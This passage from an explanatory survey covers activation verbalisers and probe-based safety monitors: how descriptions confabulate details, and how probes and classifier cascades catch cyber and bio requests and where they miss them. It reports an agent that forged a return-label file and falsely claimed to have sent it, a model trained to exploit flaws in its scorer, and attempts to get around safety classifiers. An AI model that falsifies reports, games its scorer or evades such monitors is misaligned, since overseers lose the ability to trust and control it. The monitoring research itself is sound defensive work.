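where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many examples. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one. It was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The error doesn't depend on whether the description is readable or true.

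### How fluency hides a coarse reading

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. A verbaliser that had read only "Korean royal records" could have produced this title from its general knowledge. Likewise, a language model that has written "the text mentions a king named" will supply a likely name to complete the sentence.

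Some of these guesses will be right, just as the reader that always answered "ocean" was right whenever it detected an ocean injection.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, but recurrence is imperfect evidence because neighbouring activations may contain the same general information and lead to the same guess.

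### Checking each claim against the text

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) made this check more systematic in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They give a language model judge the description and the text up to the point where the activation was taken. The judge splits the description into separate claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. A claim that follows reasonably from the text counts as supported. The judge must quote the relevant passage whenever it labels a claim as supported or contradicted.

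A separate judge sees only the description and uses it to answer questions about the text, for example about its topic, sentiment or grammatical tense. It also tries to pick the text's true continuation from ten options. The table gives results for four NLAs that Anthropic released.

| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
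|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are informative, but more than three quarters of their claims are unsupported. In one case, the text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two resemble "Grizzell", so the activation may have contained some information about the spelling.

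These percentages cover all claims about the text, both general and specific, so they don't give a separate error rate for details. They also measure agreement with the text, not with the activation. If a text about Korean records makes the model think of a particular king, a description that names him is unsupported by the text but accurate about the model's state.

Lek and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions convey more than the topic. They paired similar texts and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for instance, give opposite answers to who lent the book. The judge answers once with the matching description and once with the description of the other text, and the score is

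log [p(correct answer | matching description) / p(correct answer | other description)].

A description that mentions only lending a book scores 0 because it fits both texts. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, the average score rose early in training from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4.

Much of that score comes from the other text's description misleading the judge. The matching description alone raised the log probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49, equivalent to raising the probability from 50% to between 68% and 82%. The descriptions therefore contain some information specific to each text, although some of the questions may concern broad differences, such as whether a review is favourable.

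The two studies disagree on how training affects confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in NLAs for Claude models stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true details

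A description can contain false details and still allow good reconstruction. Suppose, for example, that there are many topics, each with its own two dimensions. For texts about one dynasty, the activation is (0.98, 0.2) if the text names king A and (0.98, −0.2) if it names king B. The two kings are equally common. Each activation has a length of about 1, and because there are many topics, the average squared distance from the overall mean is also about 1. The reconstructor learns the mapping from descriptions to activations that gives the smallest error.

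| What the description contains | Best reconstruction | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynasty and correct king | exact | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dynasty only | (1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Dynasty and a king chosen at random | (1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Dynasty and always the wrong king | exact | 0 | 1.00 |

When the summary names a king at random, the reconstructor learns to ignore the name, so a false name lowers the reward no more than leaving the name out. When the named king is always wrong, the reconstructor learns to swap the names. The mislabelled probe that had maximum mutual information but was never right had the same problem. Training on accurate summaries first makes a systematic swap unlikely, but the reward does not prevent it.

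Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a paraphrase would normally keep a wrong name, so this test can't detect false details that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

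The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues show that when activations and estimates have length 1, the smallest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error is 2 with or without the description.

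Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps tell them apart. Compared with standard NLAs trained on the same models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma, and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. Accuracy on the questions about the text changed by less than one point. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require the text to support the claims either.

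### Separate questions about gist and detail

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reward their system, AVPO, separately for capturing the gist of a text and its details. AVPO tries to reconstruct the text from the activation of its last token. A separate model that sees only the reconstruction then answers one question about the gist and one about a detail.

For each activation, AVPO writes eight candidate texts. Each receives a score of

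0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × overlap,

where overlap measures how well the names and numbers match those in the original. Direct preference optimisation, the method that taught OLMo to detect injections, then makes the system favour better candidates over worse ones. The table gives the scores for activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. UAV is an earlier verbaliser trained on questions, and AVPO used a smaller Qwen model to write the text.

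| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 38.0% | 46.5% |
| LatentQA | 42.2% | 52.7% |
| UAV | 45.4% | 53.1% |
| AVPO before preference training | 34.6% | 43.3% |
| AVPO after preference training | 62.5% | 62.3% |

Preference training improved both scores considerably. But the same model provided the training rewards and graded this test, so AVPO may have partly learned what that model tends to accept.

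The earlier methods did better on details than on gist, which is surprising because the NLAs' themes were more reliable than their specifics. One possible reason is that a detail with only a few plausible answers may be easier to guess than the main point of a text. To compare the two scores, we also need to know how often a model would answer each kind of question correctly without any description.

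Training on one kind of question also affected the other. In a test with a Qwen model, rewarding only gist raised the detail score from 33.5% to 42.2%, while rewarding only detail raised it to 40.5%. Both rewards reduced the overlap in names and numbers, so a higher detail score doesn't necessarily mean more accurate names.

A test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes shows this more clearly. The three earlier methods gave the patient's correct name in 1% to 9% of cases and a made-up name in 87% to 99%. AVPO gave the correct name in 3% and a made-up name in only 10%, so it mostly avoided false names by leaving the name out. It gave the correct sex in 70% of cases, the same as a model that received no description. But on harmful requests, it identified the intent 77% of the time, compared with at most 66% for the earlier methods.

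### A worked example

Zhao and colleagues mention a text which states that the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards took place on March 9, 2002, with Carl Reiner as host. A simple scoring sheet could have two topic items (an awards ceremony, for film directors) and four detail items (the edition, the day, the year and the host). Here are three invented descriptions:

- Vague: "An awards ceremony for film directors took place."
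- Mixed: "The 54th awards ceremony for film directors took place on March 12, 2002, hosted by Steve Martin."
- Confabulated: "The 30th awards ceremony for film directors took place on June 5, 1978, hosted by Bob Hope."

| Description | Topic items correct | Details correct | Details wrong | Details missing | All items correct | Claims false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33% | 0% |
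| Mixed | 2 of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Confabulated | 2 of 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 33% | 67% |

The vague and confabulated descriptions get the same share of items correct, so that measure can't distinguish them. The share of false claims can, but it makes the vague description look best even though it contains no details. Scoring topic and details separately, and counting wrong details separately from missing ones, shows what each description gets right, gets wrong and leaves out. All three descriptions have a perfect topic score, so that score doesn't show whether to trust the name of the host.

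Even the two correct details in the mixed description could be lucky guesses. To check, a researcher could score the same description against a text about the same awards in another year, with a different edition, date and host. Over many such pairs of texts, descriptions from a verbaliser that only guesses would match the wrong text about as often as the right one.

### Does a description add anything to the input?

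An accurate description of a model's activations can contain only information that was already in the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers provide anything more. They used six sets of questions from earlier work, including questions about which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same type of model the input text and the question but no activations.

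One of the two verbalisers was a model trained on LatentQA. The other was Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that has not been trained to interpret activations. It does this at each layer in turn and counts as correct if any of the resulting answers is right.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

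Neither verbaliser had a higher average than the baseline. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. Those answers also averaged 64% over the six sets. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. Results on these questions can't rule out that the verbalisers work this way, though the experiment doesn't show that they do.

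To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people. One version gave people attributes that fit stereotypes associated with their names, another shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes.

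| Invented people | Input text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attributes | 15.2% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shuffling the attributes removed most of LatentQA's success. When the verbaliser received activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts that model had learned. This suggests that the verbaliser read only the name from the activations and guessed the attributes from it.

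Li and colleagues then trained the verbaliser itself on made-up people. Its accuracy averaged 24% when the target model had also been trained on them, and 27% when the target model had not. So the verbaliser's answers seem to have come from its own training, or from guessing among the few options for each attribute.

The zeros are harder to interpret because the activations that the verbalisers received may not have contained the facts, even though the target model had learned them. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 25%, with up to ten options per attribute, so it is little evidence that the facts were there. However, Bersia and Gaintseva cite Karvonen and colleagues' finding that one kind of verbaliser, the Activation Oracle, recovers information that a model learned in fine-tuning and that its input doesn't contain.

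### Descriptions of what a model is thinking

Lek and colleagues' judge skips claims about hidden computation because the text can't confirm them, though these are often the claims users most want to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them by intervention. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit references with mouse references, passed both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation. Claude then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

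The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned no particular answer. These results show that the edited content can affect the model in the expected way, but not that every other claim in the descriptions is correct.

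NLA descriptions also showed signs of evaluation awareness more often on safety and capability tests than in ordinary use, even when Claude didn't mention being tested. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce these signs. But turning a multiple-choice question into a chat message also changes its format, which confounded Devbunova's standard probe. Some descriptions counted as signs of awareness only named a benchmark's format. Better evidence comes from steering Claude towards or away from its representation of being tested, which moved the NLA's readings in the expected direction.

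In another test, investigators used an NLA to study a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Some of the NLA's descriptions named a fictional Oxford study of those flaws, which was in the model's training data but not in the NLA's. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so the study's name could have come from the verbaliser rather than the activations. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention the scoring system, which suggests that the descriptions also depended on the activations.

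### An oracle that learned not to read

Bersia and Gaintseva studied a case where the system reading the activations failed even though the information was available. They fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to play a guessing game. Each copy had one secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and learned to give hints without saying the word. The researchers then trained Activation Oracles on activations from these copies and compared them with an oracle trained on the original model. The table shows how often each oracle identified the word for copies trained only on the game.

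| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was particularly bad at finding "leaf", giving it a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the reverse.

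A plausible explanation is that the trace of the secret was present for every question in the oracle's training. It therefore wouldn't have helped the oracle choose between answers, and ignoring it would have improved performance on other questions.

Linear probes inside the oracles could still distinguish which of the five secrets was present. With activations from hints, the probes were about 93% accurate near the oracle's last layers, compared with 20% for guessing. But at the same depth, the leaf oracle's own output conversion ranked "leaf" about 8,800th among possible tokens, compared with third for the oracle trained on the original model.

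Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their probes on the game-playing copies could have learned to recognise the copies rather than the word, because the training and test data included examples from the same copies. The probes inside the oracles have the same weakness, since each secret came from only two copies.

Two other results don't depend on these probes. The oracle trained on the original model could name the secret from the copies' activations, so those activations contained the information. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuned changes from layers 18 to 23 of the affected oracles, the correct word became more likely again. The failure therefore arose at least partly in how those oracles processed the information.

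A reader's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations. Someone who had used only the leaf oracle might have concluded that the model had no representation of "leaf", which a single successful reader of the same activations would disprove. Even if every available reader fails, the information may still be there, for the same reasons that a failed probe can't prove absence.

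A useful check on an oracle has to involve the concept in question, because an oracle that can't name "leaf" could still name "moon" and pass a general check. For example, one could test whether the oracle can name "leaf" in activations from another model known to represent it. If it can't, its failure to report "leaf" elsewhere is no evidence that the concept is absent.

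## Probes used as monitors

A verbaliser is a language model, so using one to screen every request can be expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that checking all traffic with a second language model could double the cost if it is as capable as the first. A probe adds only a small calculation to activations the model has already computed. But it outputs a single number, and someone has to decide what to do when that number is high.

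### When a coarse reading is enough

An alarm changes the odds that a request is harmful according to Bayes' rule:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of harmful requests flagged ÷ share of harmless requests flagged)

Suppose a coarse probe flags 95% of security questions, regardless of who asks them, and 1% of other requests. The probe is 95 times as likely to flag an attacker's question as a request for a recipe, so an alarm is strong evidence for the former over the latter. But an alarm doesn't change the odds that a question came from an attacker rather than a defender, because the probe flags both kinds of question at the same rate.

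A probe reading that identifies only a broad category can justify a closer examination, and it is enough on its own when that category is the target. For example, a shop that doesn't want its assistant to answer medical questions only needs to detect that a question is medical.

Treating the alarm as more specific than it is can mislead people. If the service labels its alarms "attacks" and counts them each week, the count will also rise when news of a software flaw makes more defenders ask questions. Someone reading the weekly counts could mistake that rise for a wave of attacks.

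### Anthropic's cheap monitors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes that flag requests for help with biological weapons. They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and compared the probes with separate classifiers built from language models of various sizes.

The results depended heavily on how a probe combined information from different tokens. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which cost about 0.6% as much to run as the largest model. A harmful request can be a small part of a long prompt, and averaging dilutes it. Another probe scored each token and kept a running average,

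average at token t = 0.5 × score at token t + 0.5 × average at token t − 1,

and used the highest value that the average reached. It performed better than a classifier with about 2% of the largest model's cost, and itself cost almost nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues measured performance only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. They consider the ordinary AUROC unreliable for evaluating monitors because it also counts performance at false-positive rates that no service would accept.

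Some of the harmless test prompts came from a benchmark with many requests that only seem harmful. The benchmark did not focus on weapons, so a good score on it can't show whether a probe distinguishes a would-be attacker from a biologist.

### A short request in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues studied the same problem for cyberattacks, with probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. To test the probes on long inputs, they put short requests before, after or between large collections of code, often totalling close to a million tokens. They also tested the probes on harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a past breach worked.

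| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
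| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 14.1% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still computes an average, so over a million tokens many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones.

Taking the highest value avoids dilution but creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of 900,000 positions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless prompt would set it off with probability 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%. This is probably why the running average from Anthropic's work caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts. It also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

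The selected probe combines the two approaches. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The windows are short enough that surrounding text doesn't dilute a request, and averaging within them reduces the influence of a single odd token. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

The selected probe flags 91.4% of short attacks and 6.7% of harmless security requests, a ratio of about 14, so it detects more than the topic of computer security. Most of its alarms can still be false when attackers are rare. In the invented service with ten attackers among 10,000 security questions, a probe with these rates would catch about nine attackers and flag about 670 other people.

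When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security request. This weighting favours a probe that rarely flags ordinary traffic, even if it sometimes fails to distinguish defenders from attackers.

### Dividing the work between two stages

A second, larger classifier can check the 680 or so flagged questions using far less compute than it would need for all 10,000. The probe then only has to detect anything that might be an attack, and the larger classifier identifies which cases are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the advantage for a system that screens with a small classifier first. Because the system escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them, the small classifier can flag more traffic without causing many refusals. Together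 with other improvements, this arrangement reduced the computation required by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness. Combining activation probes with separate classifiers improved performance further.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the larger classifier,

where f is the share of harmless requests that the probe passes on. With their illustrative cost of 0.1% for the probe, and f at 5%, the total is 5.1% of what the larger classifier would cost on all traffic. In their tests, a probe as the first stage reduced the cost more than tenfold without much loss of performance. Some combinations even did slightly better than the larger classifier alone, probably because the two made different mistakes and the probe removed some requests that the larger classifier would have wrongly flagged.

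The arrangement has a strict limit:

share of attacks caught = share the probe flags × share of those that the larger classifier confirms

A two-stage monitor can't catch a larger share of attacks than its probe flags. If the averaging probe from the table had screened the long prompts at the same threshold, even a perfect second stage would have caught at most 0.9% of the attacks, because the probe wouldn't have passed on the rest. With the selected probe, the limit is 97%. An operator can raise the limit by lowering the probe's threshold, but this sends more traffic to the second stage, which uses more compute. If the probe gives some kinds of attack the same scores as ordinary requests, then at any threshold it flags those attacks only as often as it flags ordinary requests.

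Missed cases also distort later evaluations. If reviewers look only at flagged requests, they can count the false alarms but not the cases the probe missed. Sending a small random sample of unflagged requests to the larger classifier would give an estimate of how many were missed, though a rare kind of attack might need a very large sample.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests that score above the upper threshold count as attacks, and a language model examines only the uncertain ones between the two. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges for these errors are wide and mostly overlap.

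The upper threshold needs a more discriminating probe than the lower one. A coarse probe may give its highest score to a defender's detailed technical question, because the question is so plainly about security. A high score would then be good evidence of the topic but no evidence of an attack, so skipping the second stage on a high score makes sense only if the probe separates attacks from similar harmless requests.

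### Agents that misreport their work

Monitors can also look for problems in a model's own behaviour. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem, while another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label.

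A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what had happened and labelled the misleading ones. Most of these were falsifications, explicit claims that the record contradicts. Zhang and colleagues then fed the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. They used the highest token score in each transcript as the score for the whole run.

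The table gives results for runs by Gemini agents. The combined detector raises an alarm if a probe for falsification, concealment or evasive wording crosses its threshold.

| Target | Deceptive and other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 and 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 and 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

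The falsification probe has a high AUROC of 0.979, but it misses 16 of 37 deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate and 30 at 1%. A monitor has to use a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all honest runs, and many deceptive runs score below it.

These rates are also imprecise because there are so few positive cases that each run accounts for 2.7 percentage points. All but two of the deceptive runs were falsifications, so the combined result provides almost no evidence about detecting concealment or evasion.

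The false-positive rates refer to single neutral turns, whereas an agent's run lasts 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, of honest runs. The AUROC implies a much lower figure, provided that it uses the same run scores. It means that an honest run outscores a deceptive one in only 2.1% of pairs. Any honest run above the threshold outscores all of the 43.2% of deceptive runs below it. If F is the share of honest runs flagged, then

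F × 0.432 ≤ 0.021,

so F is at most about 4.9%. Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few runs, or the neutral turns used for calibration differ from those in the test runs.

What the probe detects is less clear. The activations come from a model that reads the transcript, so they can't directly reveal what the Gemini agent intended. False reports may also follow failed actions more often than honest reports do. If so, a probe that detected only trouble during the task would score well. Comparing false and honest reports of the same failure, as in the return-label task, would test whether the probe detects only trouble.

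### How many alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, 100 of which end in a false report. Assume that its probe catches the same shares of deceptive runs as the falsification probe did, and that the false-positive rates apply to whole runs.

| Honest runs flagged | Deceptive runs caught | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
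| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 99 | 84% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 198 | 78% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

About four in five alarms are false at every threshold. Even a probe that caught all 100 deceptive runs at the 2% setting would raise almost twice as many false alarms as true ones, because there are 99 honest runs for each deceptive one.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common deception is. Zhang and colleagues judged about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive. At that rate, and with the 2% setting, 10% of alarms would be false. If one run in 10,000 were deceptive, 99.7% of alarms would be false. Rates this low are realistic for some problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

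A second stage helps considerably. Suppose the company has a larger model examine the 255 runs flagged at the 2% setting, and it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 51 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 84% of the final alarms are correct. The larger model never examines the other 43 deceptive runs, because the probe did not flag them.

### Anomaly detectors

All these probes need examples of what they should detect. An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, and measures how far a new activation lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

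D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here h is the new activation, μ is the average normal activation, and Σ describes how normal activations vary. Suppose they vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A shift of 1 from μ then gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The detector is coarse by design, since it gives two anomalies at the same distance the same score, whatever they represent.

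The research group EleutherAI tested such detectors on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They fine-tuned the model to answer questions accurately when the prompt contained one set of names, and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained another. They trained the detectors only on examples of the accurate behaviour on easy questions, then tested whether the detectors could flag the unreliable behaviour on hard questions with new names.

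The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 over ten datasets. A method that could also analyse the unlabelled test examples as a group reached 0.936. The Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on seven of the datasets, but only 0.568 on one about logical inference. A detector that used estimates of how each attention head affected the answer reached 0.908 on that dataset, so the information was available in another form.

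EleutherAI trained a more specific probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. It did worse, averaging 0.642 at detecting the unreliable behaviour. A broad probe has an advantage when nobody knows in advance what kind of failure to look for.

A detector that flags anything unusual also responds to harmless changes. On questions about city populations, EleutherAI found that easy and hard questions had visibly different activations even when the model answered both accurately. A threshold set on easy questions could therefore flag many hard ones. The AUROC would not show this, because it compares accurate and unreliable behaviour only among the hard questions. An anomaly alarm is a reason to investigate what changed.

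### Whether the score survives a change of hardware settings

A deployed model may handle different numbers of requests at once, or store its numbers with less precision than it did when the probe was trained. These changes affect rounding, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effects with 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

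| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed. The rate rises later because rounding sometimes changes which word the model writes, and the model then continues from a different text. Where the text stayed the same, the verdicts hardly changed. With the most precise number format, changing only the number of simultaneous requests altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

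Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because new errors and new correct verdicts nearly cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. For probes on generated text, he also suggests running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their transcripts.

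Safety monitors may be less stable because they have to make harder distinctions, which leave more cases close to the threshold. Stability also doesn't show what a probe detects, since a probe that detects only capital letters could give the same result under every setting.

### What developers say their monitors detect

Anthropic's public documents describe monitors that differ greatly in breadth. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, new classifiers in Fable 5 trigger on topics related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among others. These classifiers are coarse in the same way as a probe that detects an internal state without identifying its content, though the card doesn't call them probes. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and show the user which model answered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,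 in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions that cause this "sometimes comically" broad. The response is mild enough to make a coarse classifier defensible, although a biologist whose harmless question is flagged still gets a weaker model.

For cybersecurity, the stated target is narrower. Anthropic says it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. According to the Opus 5 system card, the model may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often need to examine. A detector of security topics couldn't tell these two tasks apart. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Opus 5 uses a probe on all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language-model classifier, which would then make the finer distinction. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system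 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber use.

A claim that a monitor distinguishes categories should be supported by a table comparing true categories with the monitor's verdicts, including its verdicts on the harmless requests closest to each prohibited category. Red-teaming instead tests whether testers can defeat a safeguard. Its results also depend on how much of the system was tested. In a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

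Anthropic also uses internal activations to study the models themselves. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes monitoring for unspoken awareness of misbehaviour, awareness of being tested or graded, negative reactions, and motives for stopping a task early. These labels are as specific as "deception", and the crossed experiments showed that format can be mistaken for awareness of a test. When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. This supports the claim that the representation affects behaviour, but doesn't show what else raises the monitor's score.

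*Emotion Probes*, another outside summary, lists three kinds of support for the emotion probes in the Mythos Preview card. Steering along the emotion vectors shifts the model's preferences in the expected direction, the probes' scores correlate with behaviour, and Anthropic treats agreement between probes, behaviour and self-reports as modest evidence that all three track something real. A probe labelled "afraid" could have all three kinds of support even if it detected unpleasant emotion in general. The comparison with neighbouring emotions described earlier would show whether it detects fear specifically.
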